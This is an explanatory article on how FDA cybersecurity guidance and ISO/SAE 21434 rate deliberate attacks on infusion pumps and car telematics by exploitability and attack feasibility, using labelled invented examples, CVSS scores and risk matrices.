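# Rating the likelihood of deliberate attack by exploitability in medical device and vehicle security

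## Why deliberate attacks are hard to express as probabilities

Medical devices and road vehicles now contain software and network connections, so their makers have to consider deliberate attacks as well as parts that might break. The established method for breakage is to estimate how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, and to act on the two together. For attacks, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, replace the probability estimate with a rating of how hard the attack would be. Companies that develop AI systems have a similar problem when they try to judge whether people will misuse a model.

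### Risk in ISO 14971

Medical device makers manage risk under ISO 14971, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard whose current edition dates from 2019. Jos van Vroonhoven, convener of the working group responsible for the standard, explains its terms in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as electricity, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The 2007 edition, which Malaysia adopted as the Department of Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009), combined the same two components.

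Makers often express the probability of harm, P, as P1 × P2. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that such a situation leads to harm.

ISO works through an example in its companion guidance, ISO/TR 24971:2020, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Medical Devices* (2023). The insulation on a wire inside a device cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off (0.1). The user switches the device on (0.1) and removes the cover (0.1). Multiplying the four gives a P1 of 0.00001 that the user is exposed to a bare wire at 220 volts. P2 is 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death. The probability of death is therefore one in 100 million. This rates as "improbable" (under one in a million), the lowest level on the guidance's sample scale, which goes up to "frequent" (one in a thousand or more).

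The multiplication is only valid because the four events are independent. Cracked insulation does not make anyone more inclined to take the cover off.

### A stuck valve and a changed dose

Consider an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Its maker has 10,000 of them in hospitals, and together they deliver 5 million infusions a year. (All the figures for this pump are invented for illustration.)

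An infusion pump has a valve that stops the drug from running in freely. Bench tests and service records show that the valve sticks open once in 10,000 infusions, and a separate alarm catches the fault 99 times in 100. P1, the probability that a patient gets an unnoticed overdose, is therefore 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million infusions. Clinical records suggest that one such overdose in 20 causes serious injury, so P2 is 0.05 and P, the overall probability of serious injury, is one in 20 million infusions. With five million infusions a year, the maker should expect five unnoticed overdoses a year and one serious injury every four years. It can decide whether that is tolerable, and if it fits a better valve, it can calculate how much the risk has fallen.

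Now suppose the pump also accepts dose commands over the hospital network without checking who sent them, and someone uses this to raise a patient's dose. The patient is in the same danger as before, but most of the earlier probability calculation no longer applies.

| Quantity | Valve sticks open | Attacker changes the dose |
|---|---|---|
| First event | 1 in 10,000 infusions, from tests and service records | No rate: somebody must find the weakness and decide to use it |
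| Alarm misses it | 1 in 100 | Up to 1, if the attacker can silence the alarm |
| P1 | 1 in a million infusions | Unknown |
| P2, serious injury | 1 in 20 | Doctors can estimate it for a given dose, but the attacker picks the dose |
| Serious injuries a year | 0.25 | Unknown: perhaps none for years, then many at once |

P1 no longer applies to a deliberate attack, though P2 still does in part, since a body responds to an overdose in the same way whatever caused it. The alarm figure, which was available for the accidental case, is meaningless here because it assumed that the alarm and the valve fail separately. A person who controls the pump can make both fail together.

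The network weakness also differs from the valve in the type of fault involved. ISO distinguishes random faults, which come from causes such as corrosion and wear and often have a numerical probability, from systematic faults, which come from errors in design, manufacture or maintenance and stay latent until a particular combination of inputs or conditions triggers them. A pump that obeys any command it receives has a systematic fault. ISO warns that there is no agreed method for quantifying the probability of such faults, even without an attacker, and advises makers to focus on preventing them. An attacker adds to the difficulty by searching for the triggering combination, which might never occur by chance.

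### The vocabulary of attack

FDA defines most of the working terms in two guidance documents. *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) covers devices already on sale, and *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) covers devices awaiting FDA review. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, procedure, control or people's behaviour that somebody or something could exploit, such as the pump's failure to check who sent a command. A threat is any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system, for instance by unauthorised access or altering data. It need not be a person, although it is in the pump example.

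In its 2016 document, FDA uses "exploit" to mean an event in which a threat acts on a vulnerability, by accident or on purpose. Security engineers more often mean the code or procedure for using a vulnerability, and only an exploit in this sense can be sold or reused. Exploitability is how readily an attacker can use a vulnerability, given the technical means the attack requires.

In the vehicle standard, ISO/SAE 21434, an attack path is the sequence of steps an attacker takes to reach a harmful result, such as getting onto the hospital network, finding the pump, sending the command and silencing the alarm. Attack feasibility is how easily someone can carry out those steps, and the standard grades it on four levels from high to very low. Feasibility applies to the whole path, which may involve several weaknesses, whereas exploitability usually applies to a single weakness. Neither includes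 an estimate of whether anyone wants to carry out the attack.

### Can it be done, will anyone try, how often will it happen

In ordinary speech "How likely is an attack on this pump?" can be any of three questions. Can it be done, and by whom? Will anyone try? How often will it happen? For the valve only the last one arises, because valves don't try. For an attack, a simple product connects them:

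injuries per year = attempts per year × share of attempts that succeed × P2

Feasibility affects the probability that an attempted attack succeeds. It also affects the probability that someone attempts one, since more people can carry out an easy attack and each needs fewer resources to do it. But it does not determine that probability, and even an easy attack injures no one if nobody attempts it.

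Peter Bernard Ladkin makes the fullest argument for keeping these questions apart in *The Notion of Security Risk* (2017), a chapter on safety-related systems. He describes five levels through which a vulnerability passes before it does deliberate harm. At the first, nobody knows of it; at the second, somebody does, but no exploit exists; at the third, an exploit exists; at the fourth, there is also a way to get it into the target system; and at the fifth, it is installed and has only to run. Until an exploit exists, the chance of harm is the chance that the system enters the dangerous state by itself, which a safety engineer can treat as a frequency. After that, Ladkin argues, the outcome depends mostly on social facts. His example is an intruder who has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to break something. No engineering concept gives the probability of that, and it can change within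 hours without any change to the device.

Ladkin would therefore have engineers rate what is possible, based on how few barriers remain between the vulnerability and the harm, and how severe the harm would be. He calls this "possibilistic" risk, after the sociologist Lee Clarke. However, a maker cannot observe that a vulnerability is "unknown to anybody", or that no exploit exists, only that it has not heard of one. The lower levels of the rating therefore depend on a guess about what strangers know, which is somewhat like the guess about motive that Ladkin wants to keep out.

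### The premises of the argument against probability

The general argument rests on four premises, and they do not all carry the same weight.

The record of attacks is thin. The failure rate of an infusion pump's valve comes from millions of infusions, but there is no comparable count of attacks on devices. FDA concludes in its 2026 guidance that manufacturers cannot quantify the likelihood of an incident from historical data or modelling. The incidents it gives as background include the WannaCry ransomware, which hit hospital systems and devices around the world, and a 2020 ransomware attack on a German hospital that forced patients to go elsewhere. These incidents were serious, but none involved somebody changing the dose on a pump, so a manufacturer could not use them to calculate a rate for that kind of attack.

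A second premise is that attackers adapt. Ladkin describes a protective device in a building's electrical system that, on experience, malfunctions once a year, a risk the safety analysis accepts. An intruder then reprograms the device to fail. Staff reset it, but the intruder does the same thing the next day, so a yearly fault becomes a daily one. No amount of past data would have predicted this, because the old figure measured only accidental malfunctions. Attackers also adapt to defences. If a maker closes the easiest route, they can look for the second easiest, whereas wear and corrosion don't respond to what the maker does.

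Attack tools also change quickly. In 2016, FDA listed the availability of exploits and exploit toolkits among the reasons the probability of an exploit is hard to estimate. An attack that takes a specialist months to develop may take a novice an afternoon once the specialist has published the code. A device can stay in use for years, and FDA expects the exploitability of a known vulnerability to rise over that time. Valves also age, but gradually, and service records show the change.

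Finally, an exploit is reusable. A stuck valve in one pump does not make other pumps more likely to fail, but an attacker who learns to change the dose on one pump can use the same command on every pump with the same software. The difficulty of discovering the exploit then no longer protects anyone. FDA notes that a single vulnerability might affect every device in a manufacturer's portfolio.

Attackers' ability to adapt seems to be the most important reason, because it explains why even a good record of past attacks might mislead. A thin record is a present limitation that can ease as more attacks are recorded. Reuse of an attack makes injuries arrive in clusters, so an average per infusion leaves out what the maker most needs to know. It is still possible to assign a probability, as insurers do when they price earthquake risk, even though earthquakes also cluster.

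The probability of a deliberate attack can sometimes be estimated. Insurers set premiums for burglary, even though burglars act deliberately and adapt, because there are many burglaries to count. Forecasters use the record of attacks on ordinary computer software, which is far larger than the record for infusion pumps. An expert can always state odds for an attack on a pump too, but it is hard to do so with the precision that safety engineering requires. Each of the three middle levels on ISO's sample scale spans a factor of ten. An estimate of "somewhere between one in a hundred and one in ten million" would cover all five levels, so it could not be used to choose among them.

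A drawback of leaving motive out of the rating is that a pump on a general ward gets the same score as an identical one attached to a head of state. The attack is equally feasible in both cases, but most people would consider it more likely against the head of state.

### What ISO's own guidance allows

ISO 14971 does not require a number for everything. Splitting P into P1 and P2 is optional, and where data are poor, ISO prefers a qualitative judgment by experts to a quantitative estimate with high uncertainty. The guidance that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints has a short list of harms whose probability is "difficult to estimate", including software failure, poorly understood new hazards, and "sabotage or tampering with a medical device".

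Whether sabotage belongs in the analysis is less clear. Van Vroonhoven places it among acts that manufacturers usually cannot reasonably foresee and that can therefore fall outside risk management. He adds that this is not a fixed rule, since hacking is a kind of sabotage that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee.

ISO offers several options for such harms. A maker can give a broad range for the probability, or argue that it is no higher than some value. If it can estimate only one of P1 and P2, it can set the other to 1. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, the software standard IEC 62304 similarly requires makers to assume that the probability of a software failure is 1. If the maker cannot estimate the probability of harm at all, it judges the risk on severity alone and tries to prevent the hazardous situation entirely or stop it from leading to harm. If it can do neither,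 it reduces the severity.

These rules are sensible for a single hazard. ISO says that setting an unknown probability to 1 helps when the resulting risk is either plainly negligible or plainly too high. If the pump's maker set P1 to 1 and kept P2 at 0.05, it would have to record an expected 250,000 serious injuries a year from the network weakness. Nobody would believe that figure, but it does indicate that the weakness needs fixing.

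But FDA acknowledges that no device can be completely secure, and a maker with forty vulnerabilities has to fix some before others. Suppose two of them would let an attacker deliver the same overdose. Anyone on the internet can reach the first, while the second requires a screwdriver and an hour alone with the pump. The two rank equally on severity alone, and they still rank equally when P1 is set to 1 for both.

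## How FDA tells manufacturers to rate exploitability

FDA would have the pump's maker rank those two vulnerabilities by how easy each is to exploit, without estimating how often either attack will happen. The one that anyone on the internet can reach ranks above the one that requires a screwdriver. The 2016 guidance on devices already on sale contains the rating procedure. The guidance of 3 February 2026, on devices awaiting review, gives the reasoning and adds rules for products that have no history yet.

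### Why FDA turns away from probability

FDA gives its reasoning in one paragraph of section V.A.2 of the 2026 guidance. It notes that cybersecurity failures can be intentional or unintentional, infers that they are therefore difficult to predict, and infers from this that nobody can quantify their likelihood. It concludes that security assessment should focus on exploitability.

This argument has a gap. Engineers often do quantify unintentional failures, and "difficult to predict" is a weaker claim than "impossible to quantify". Matthew Hazelett, a cybersecurity policy analyst at the agency, came closer to the real reason in FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2023). He said that these risks depend on a human actor or some other threat that traditional methods cannot model. His reason is a version of the argument that attackers adapt.

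FDA recommends that manufacturers assess safety and security separately and connect the two assessments, because ISO 14971 starts from probability and security assessment does not.

FDA's guidance on rating exploitability does not bind manufacturers. FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and that a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) still advises companies to check their practices against the guidance.

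One of FDA's terms, "uncontrolled risks", has legal force. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in effect since March 2023, requires makers of "cyber devices" (roughly, devices with software and some way of connecting to the internet) to patch critical vulnerabilities "that could cause uncontrolled risks" as soon as possible, without waiting for the next regular update. FDA explains the term by referring to its 2016 guidance, so a voluntary rating method now helps determine what the law requires.

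### How the wording hardened

In 2016, FDA wrote that estimating the probability of an exploit is "very difficult" in many cases. It also told manufacturers to assess the likelihood of a threat, and of somebody exploiting a vulnerability, while designing a device. By September 2023, FDA said that quantifying the likelihood is not possible, and the 2026 text repeats this almost word for word. FDA cites no new evidence for the stronger claim in that passage.

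Later revisions have largely kept the rating method. FDA announced a new version in June 2025. According to a vendor's summary, CyberMed's *Cybersecurity Guidance Update from FDA on June 27, 2025* (2025), it had about 1,300 tracked changes but the same core requirements. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* that the February 2026 revision mainly replaced references to FDA's old quality system regulation with references to the new one.

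### Rating exploitability under the 2016 guidance

Before a manufacturer rates any vulnerability, FDA asks it to define the device's essential performance, meaning the clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer should also establish how badly a failure of those functions could hurt patients, and what level of risk it will accept. Then, for each vulnerability, it rates the exploitability and the severity of the harm to patients, and combines the two ratings.

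When there are no data on probability, FDA accepts the conventional defaults of making a "reasonable worst-case estimate" or setting the probability to one. It suggests that manufacturers instead use a scoring tool, such as version 3.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public method that scores software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10.

FDA lists eleven CVSS factors that a manufacturer can use "in assessing exploitability". They describe quite different things:

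| What the factors describe | Factors on FDA's list |
|---|---|
| How hard the attack is | Attack vector (physical, local, adjacent or network), attack complexity, privileges required, user interaction |
| Whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component | Scope |
| What the attack damages | Confidentiality impact, integrity impact, availability impact |
| What people know about the vulnerability so far | Exploit code maturity, remediation level, report confidence |

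The three impact factors measure the consequences of an attack, not how easy it is. Integrity impact, for instance, measures how far an attacker can alter data, which on an infusion pump includes the dose. A manufacturer that uses the whole list will count these consequences twice. It will give a dose-changing attack a higher exploitability rating because of its consequences, then rate the severity of those same consequences in the next step.

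Three invented vulnerabilities in the pump show how much this matters. Their scores are CVSS 3.0 base scores, which leave out the three factors in the last row of the table above.

| Vulnerability | Access the attacker needs | CVSS impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the dose | Any computer on the network | High for integrity | 7.5 (high) |
| Interrupt the infusion briefly | Any computer on the network | Low for availability | 5.3 (medium) |
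| Take over the pump completely | Physical access to the inside of the case | High for all three | 6.8 (medium) |

The scores rank the attacks incorrectly by how easy they are. Interrupting the infusion is exactly as easy as changing the dose, but it scores more than two points lower. It even scores lower than the takeover, which requires the attacker to open the pump.

CVSS also measures a different kind of damage from the patient harm that FDA considers. FDA does not count loss of confidential information as patient harm, but a flaw that exposed all the pump's data and did nothing else would score 7.5, the same as one that changed the dose. CVSS rates a brief interruption as low impact, although it could be dangerous for a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug, so double counting can sometimes understate the risk.

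In its guidance, FDA warns manufacturers to consider carefully how a tool weights the individual factors. An appendix has a shorter list of exploitability factors: remote exploitability, attack complexity, the privileges and user actions an attack needs, the maturity of exploit code and confidence in the report. None of these measures impact, so a manufacturer that uses the appendix avoids mixing impact into its exploitability rating.

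Another difficulty with CVSS, as Hazelett pointed out in FDA's webinar, is that it is meant to prioritise risks, not to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Scores can rank vulnerabilities without showing which ones the manufacturer may leave unfixed. He said that some manufacturers adapt CVSS for devices not yet on sale, and that version 4.0, published the day before the webinar, would probably need adapting too.

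### Severity, and the line between controlled and uncontrolled

For severity, FDA offers a five-level scale based on the 2007 edition of ISO 14971. Manufacturers may use another.

| Level | Harm to the patient |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |
| Minor | Temporary injury or impairment that needs no professional treatment |
| Serious | Injury or impairment that needs professional treatment |
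| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury |
| Catastrophic | Death |

The manufacturer can then place each vulnerability on a matrix of exploitability against severity. FDA gives an example matrix but expects each manufacturer to establish a process suited to its own product. The manufacturer must judge each risk to be either controlled, meaning the remaining risk of patient harm is acceptably low, or uncontrolled, meaning it is not. FDA acknowledges that some vulnerabilities will not fall clearly into either category, but it still wants a binary decision on them.

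It needs one because the manufacturer's duties depend on the verdict. If the risk is controlled, the fix is a routine update that the company generally doesn't have to report. If it is uncontrolled, the company should fix it as quickly as possible and must report it to FDA. The agency does not intend to enforce the reporting rule if four conditions hold:

- Nobody knows of any serious adverse event or death associated with the vulnerability.
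- The manufacturer tells its customers within 30 days, identifies interim protections and draws up a plan for a fix.
- It distributes the fix within 60 days.
- It is an active member of an organisation through which companies share information about vulnerabilities.

A binary verdict loses information and can lead to very different treatment of two vulnerabilities with almost equal risk. The manufacturer also sets the threshold itself, and it bears the consequences when a vulnerability falls on the wrong side.

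FDA's worked examples give a better idea of where it expects manufacturers to draw the line between controlled and uncontrolled risk. Two of them begin with the discovery of an open communication port that the device does not use. In one, a design feature stops anyone from installing unauthorised firmware (the device's built-in software) remotely, so an attacker would need physical access, and the manufacturer judges the risk controlled. In the other, the device has no such protection and the risk is uncontrolled, even though there are no reports of serious injury.

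In another example, an unauthorised person could reprogram an implanted device, such as a pacemaker, because of a password fixed in its software. The manufacturer rates the exploitability as moderate, but the risk is uncontrolled, even though the manufacturer knows of no attack, because the result could be death or permanent impairment. The risk for a blood gas analyser is controlled even though malware has already infected it, because the malware does not alter the data and the device still works safely.

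### The infusion pump before and after a control

Suppose the pump's maker uses three levels of exploitability and draws its line as shown in the matrix below. The matrix is invented, like the pump's other figures, but it is consistent with FDA's examples of the port and the implanted device.

| Exploitability | Negligible | Minor | Serious | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Controlled | Controlled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled |
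| Medium | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled |
| Low | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |

The pump accepts dose commands from any computer on the hospital network. An attacker needs no password and no help from staff, so the maker rates exploitability as high. Because the attacker chooses the dose, the maker can't use the injury rate from the valve's overdoses to rate severity and has to consider the worst dose the pump can deliver. That dose would kill the patient, so the maker rates severity as catastrophic. The risk is uncontrolled because exploitability is high and severity is catastrophic.

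The maker considers three controls:

| State of the pump | Exploitability | Severity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | High | Catastrophic | Uncontrolled |
| A mechanical limit on the flow rate | High | Serious | Uncontrolled |
| The hospital takes the pump off the network | Low | Catastrophic | Controlled |
| A software update makes the pump check who sent each command | Low | Catastrophic | Controlled |

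Taking the pump off the network is what FDA calls a compensating control, a protection outside the device's design that the user puts in place. In one of FDA's examples, a manufacturer has no fix ready, so within 30 days it tells hospitals to disconnect the device. The manufacturer then rates the risk as controlled, but it does not consider disconnection a long-term solution and distributes a patch within 60 days. The pump's maker could do the same, with nurses setting doses by hand until the update arrives.

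The flow limit might save lives, but on its own it does not change the result of the assessment. Unlike the valve's injury rate, these ratings do not measure how much the risk has fallen. After adding a check on the sender, the manufacturer knows only that exploitability has gone from high to low.

The verdict also depends heavily on the bottom-right cell of the matrix. A more cautious maker might decide that no risk of death is acceptable, however hard the attack. That maker would then need the flow limit as well as the sender check.

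Double counting can change whether a risk is controlled or uncontrolled in the same matrix. Suppose the brief interruption could cause a serious injury. If the maker enters its CVSS score of 5.3 as medium exploitability, the risk is controlled. If the maker considers only how easy the attack is, exploitability is high and the risk is uncontrolled. The results are reversed for the takeover that requires opening the case, which is uncontrolled on its full CVSS score and controlled on ease alone. A maker using the full scores would therefore hurry to fix the takeover and leave the remote interruption for a routine update.

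The severity scale also stops at the death of a patient, but the maker has 10,000 pumps in hospitals with the same flaw, so one attack could harm many patients. In its 2026 guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to describe how a device would withstand an attack that harms many patients at once, such as one that restarts every bedside monitor on a network. FDA adds that manufacturers may need to assess such risks differently, but it doesn't explain how or provide a sixth severity level.

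### Rating a device before anyone can attack it

Some CVSS factors make little sense for a device still in development, because nobody has attacked it, written an exploit for it, published a fix or confirmed a vulnerability report. In 2023, FDA said that exploit code maturity, remediation level and report confidence might not apply to unreleased software. The 2026 text omits that sentence but keeps the two options that followed it.

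A manufacturer can either assume the worst case and build in suitable controls, or justify a lower rating for the device's whole life, from design until the last unit goes out of use. FDA considers the whole life partly because security problems can be harder to fix once a device is on the market.

Few arguments for a lower rating last that long. The pump's maker might argue that exploitability is only medium because the format of its dose commands is secret, but somebody could work out the format in the pump's third year and publish it, and the secret would then protect none of the pumps. FDA calls such protections "inherently weak" because an outsider who has reverse-engineered them can easily imitate an authorised user. An argument based on the need to open the case would hold up better, since an attacker with a published exploit would still have to get into the patient's room.

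FDA expects exploitability to rise with age, so if a penetration tester (someone the manufacturer employs to attack its own product) exploits a vulnerability, the manufacturer should read the result as closer to the vulnerability's minimum exploitability than to its average. Attackers are likely to get better at exploiting it. The manufacturer may also eventually stop issuing security updates, and FDA wants it to warn users that their risk can be expected to rise after that.

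The manufacturer also has to state its assumptions about where the device will operate. FDA considers hospital networks "inherently hostile" and recommends assuming that an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop and replay messages. Under that assumption, an attacker's need to get into the hospital's network first is no reason to give the pump a lower rating.

Assuming that an attacker controls the network also affects the design of the control. Suppose the pump accepts only commands with a valid digital signature. The attacker cannot forge a signature, but could record a genuine command to raise the dose and resend it later. The pump would have to recognise that the command was old, for instance by checking a counter in each message. Without that check, the maker could hardly claim that the signature had reduced exploitability to low.

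FDA is stricter about devices still being designed than about those already on sale. A maker designing a pump is supposed to plan for the worst environment it expects, such as the least secure network configuration. Once the pump is in use, the maker can count a hospital's decision to disconnect it as a control.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. FDA says manufacturers should design these out of a device, without rating them, because exploitation is already under way. The rule is likely to matter most for bought-in software, such as an operating system. A flaw in the pump's own dose commands would enter the catalogue only after somebody had exploited it.

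### From the security file to the safety file

The pump's maker now has a security assessment with a verdict on each vulnerability, and a separate safety file under ISO 14971 with probabilities and severities. An attack that changes the dose belongs in both. FDA asks the manufacturer to explain how it transfers security risks into the safety assessment, and refers to two documents for details. AAMI TIR57, a technical report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, describes a process for managing security risk, with links to and from the safety process. The standard ANSI/AAMI SW96 sets specific requirements for managing security risk over a device's life, within the framework of ISO 14971. Hazelett said in 2023 that FDA had recently recognised the standard.

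The safety and security teams need information from each other's files. The security team needs the clinical knowledge in the safety file to rate severity, such as what a tenfold overdose does to a patient. The security file contains threats that a safety engineer might overlook. In FDA's example, the safety assessment accepts a software fault that clinical users trigger only occasionally. An attacker could find a way to trigger it continuously, and the risk might then be unacceptable.

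A security control can also create a safety risk. If a pump rejects every command without a valid signature, a problem with the hospital's keys may cause it to reject a genuine command and delay the patient's treatment. FDA counts delayed care among the harms that safety risk management covers, so the signature check needs its own entry in the safety file.

FDA's guidance does not say how to handle P1 and P2 when a manufacturer transfers a security risk to the safety file. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. Severity transfers easily because both files describe injuries to patients. The manufacturer can still use P2 if it assumes a particular dose, but FDA says nobody can calculate P1.

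ISO's rules allow the maker to set P1 to 1. But if P1 stays at 1 after controls are added, a control that only makes the attack harder doesn't change the result. The sender check would then show no benefit in the safety file, even though it changed the verdict in the security file from uncontrolled to controlled. Only the flow limit would show a benefit there, although it did not change the security verdict.

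The maker could instead convert exploitability to a level on its probability scale, with high becoming "frequent" and low becoming "improbable". The rating would then reflect the sender check. But over 5 million infusions a year, "frequent" on ISO's sample scale would mean at least 5,000 injured patients, and "improbable" fewer than five. Nothing in the exploitability rating supports either figure, and someone reading the file later could easily mistake them for measurements.

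Leaving P1 blank seems safer. The safety file would record the hazardous situation, its severity and the controls, and refer to the security file for the assessment of exploitability. This fits FDA's description of the two processes as "distinct but connected", but the company then cannot add security risks and ordinary risks into one total.

### Whether exploitability is a measure of likelihood

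FDA still sometimes describes exploitability in terms of likelihood. The introduction to the 2016 guidance bases the assessment on the "likelihood of exploit", the effect on the device's safety and essential performance, and the severity of patient harm. The section that explains the method reduces these to exploitability and severity of harm. FDA does not say whether exploitability means the same as the likelihood of exploit or replaces it. Later in the guidance, it refers again to reducing "the probability of exploit".

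A participant in the 2023 webinar asked which tools could determine exploitability "instead of likelihood". Hazelett corrected her, saying that FDA sees exploitability and probability as two ways of measuring likelihood, and prefers exploitability because probabilities are so hard to assess for security. Another participant, Don Peters, predicted that people would find this confusing. He preferred a note in SW96 that, as he described it, treats exploitability as a proxy.

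Exploitability is probably better described as a proxy for likelihood. It is good evidence of whether an attempted attack would succeed but weaker evidence of how many people will try, so it can stand in for likelihood only while attackers' interest stays roughly the same or rises and falls with the ease of the attack.

Suppose a criminal group announces that it will target infusion pumps but has no new technique. FDA's glossary defines exploitability as the ease and technical means of exploiting a vulnerability, so under that definition the pump's rating should stay the same. If exploitability measures likelihood, the rating should go up. FDA's rules contain support for both readings. The agency tells manufacturers to design out vulnerabilities that attackers already use, and in 2016 it recommended analysing possible threat sources, including their intent, but it did not make intent a factor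 in the exploitability rating. The manufacturer could therefore leave the pump's rating unchanged and still have a good reason to release a security update sooner.

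## Rating by attack potential in ISO/SAE 21434

The FDA lets each device manufacturer define high, medium and low exploitability. ISO/SAE 21434 gives carmakers and their suppliers more guidance. One of its example methods assigns points for the time, skill, information, access and equipment an attack requires, then converts the total into a rating.

ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) bases risk on attack feasibility and impact. An attack path consists of deliberate actions, so the analysis does not cover a part that fails by itself.

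### The steps of a threat analysis and risk assessment

The feasibility rating is part of a process called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). A company carries out a TARA on an "item", meaning the component or components that perform one vehicle function, such as braking.

A car's telematics unit is a computer that connects the car to the mobile phone network for emergency calls and remote unlocking. Suppose an attacker sends the unit malformed data over that network, takes control of it, and uses it to send braking commands to the rest of the car. The table shows how the seven activities of a TARA apply to this attack. The attack and its scores are invented for illustration.

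| Activity | In the telematics attack |
|---|---|
| Identify assets and damage scenarios | The braking commands are the asset. If somebody alters them, the car may brake fully at high speed and another vehicle may hit it |
| Identify threat scenarios | Forged commands reach the brake controller |
| Rate the impact | Severe, because people could die |
| Analyse attack paths | Mobile network, telematics unit, internal network, brake controller |
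| Rate attack feasibility | Low |
| Determine the risk value | 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Decide on treatment | Reduce the risk |

Companies rate the impact on road users, rather than on themselves, as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021), in *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, explain that this focus on road users should help different companies reach similar results, although a company may add categories for its own losses.

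A company can treat a risk by removing its source to avoid it, reducing it with security controls, sharing it through a contract or insurance, or retaining it. If the company chooses to reduce the risk, it writes a "cybersecurity goal", a high-level requirement for the design. If it shares or retains the risk, it records its reasons in a "cybersecurity claim".

### Three recommended methods

ISO/SAE 21434 requires a company to rate each attack path as high, medium, low or very low, but does not require a particular method. It recommends three methods: attack potential, the exploitability part of CVSS, and the attack vector, which considers only how close the attacker has to get. Of these, only attack potential considers how long the telematics attack takes and what equipment it needs.

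The points for attack potential appear in Annex G of the standard, which contains examples and no requirements, so a company can change the points or use another method. However, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, who assess companies against the standard, consider it a weak defence to say that a method is only recommended. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, they treat the recommended methods as the state of the art, so a company that departs from them should be able to show that its own method gives comparable results.

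### The five factors and their points

Attack potential is the effort an attack demands. The analyst picks a level for each of five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to a month 4, up to six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
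| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the vulnerability, developing an exploit and using it. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes the levels of the other factors. A proficient attacker is familiar with how the system's security behaves, while an expert also knows the relevant algorithms, hardware and attack techniques. "Multiple experts" means the attack requires experts in different fields.

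Knowledge of the item is rated separately from general skill. Restricted information is shared between companies, such as a carmaker and its supplier. Confidential information stays inside one organisation, and only a few named people have access to strictly confidential information. The window of opportunity depends on what kind of access the attacker needs and for how long. An attacker can buy specialised equipment fairly easily, but bespoke equipment has to be made for the purpose.

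The total then gives the rating:

| Attack feasibility | Total points |
|---|---|
| High | 13 or fewer |
| Medium | 14 to 19 |
| Low | 20 to 24 |
| Very low | 25 or more |

A higher total means a harder attack and therefore lower feasibility. The largest possible total is 57, so the "very low" rating covers more than half of the scale.

Elapsed time is the only factor that can take an attack out of the high band by itself. An attack that requires strictly confidential information, but that a layman could otherwise carry out in a day with ordinary tools, scores 11 and still rates as high. An attack that takes more than a month scores at least 17 and can't rate higher than medium, however easy it is in other respects.

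### Conflicting versions of the time scale

Published accounts of the points for elapsed time conflict. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) give the values in the table above. *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (Xie and Wang, 2026) gives the same points but prints "3 month" where the others have one month. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe a different scale for EVITA, an earlier European project, and Röttgermann and colleagues print a third scale, which they attribute to ISO/SAE 21434.

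| Duration of the attack | Annex G, in Breier and Hou and in Unger and colleagues | EVITA, in Abouelnaga and Jakobs | Röttgermann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One month | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Six months | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| Three years | 19 | 19 | 10 |

A six-month attack can therefore score 4, 10 or 17. Two independent accounts of Annex G support 17, so that is the figure to use. An analyst who copies the scale from a secondary source could easily be 13 points out, which is almost the width of the high band.

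### Scoring the telematics attack

Suppose the analysts expect the telematics attack to take up to a month (4 points). It requires an expert (6) with confidential knowledge of the car's internal message format (7). The window of opportunity is easy (1) because the attacker can work from anywhere, but only while the car is switched on and connected. Taking a unit apart to study its software requires specialised equipment (4).

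4 + 6 + 7 + 1 + 4 = 22

The attack's feasibility is low. Annex H of the standard has an example matrix, reproduced by Unger and colleagues, that combines feasibility and impact into a risk value:

| Attack feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

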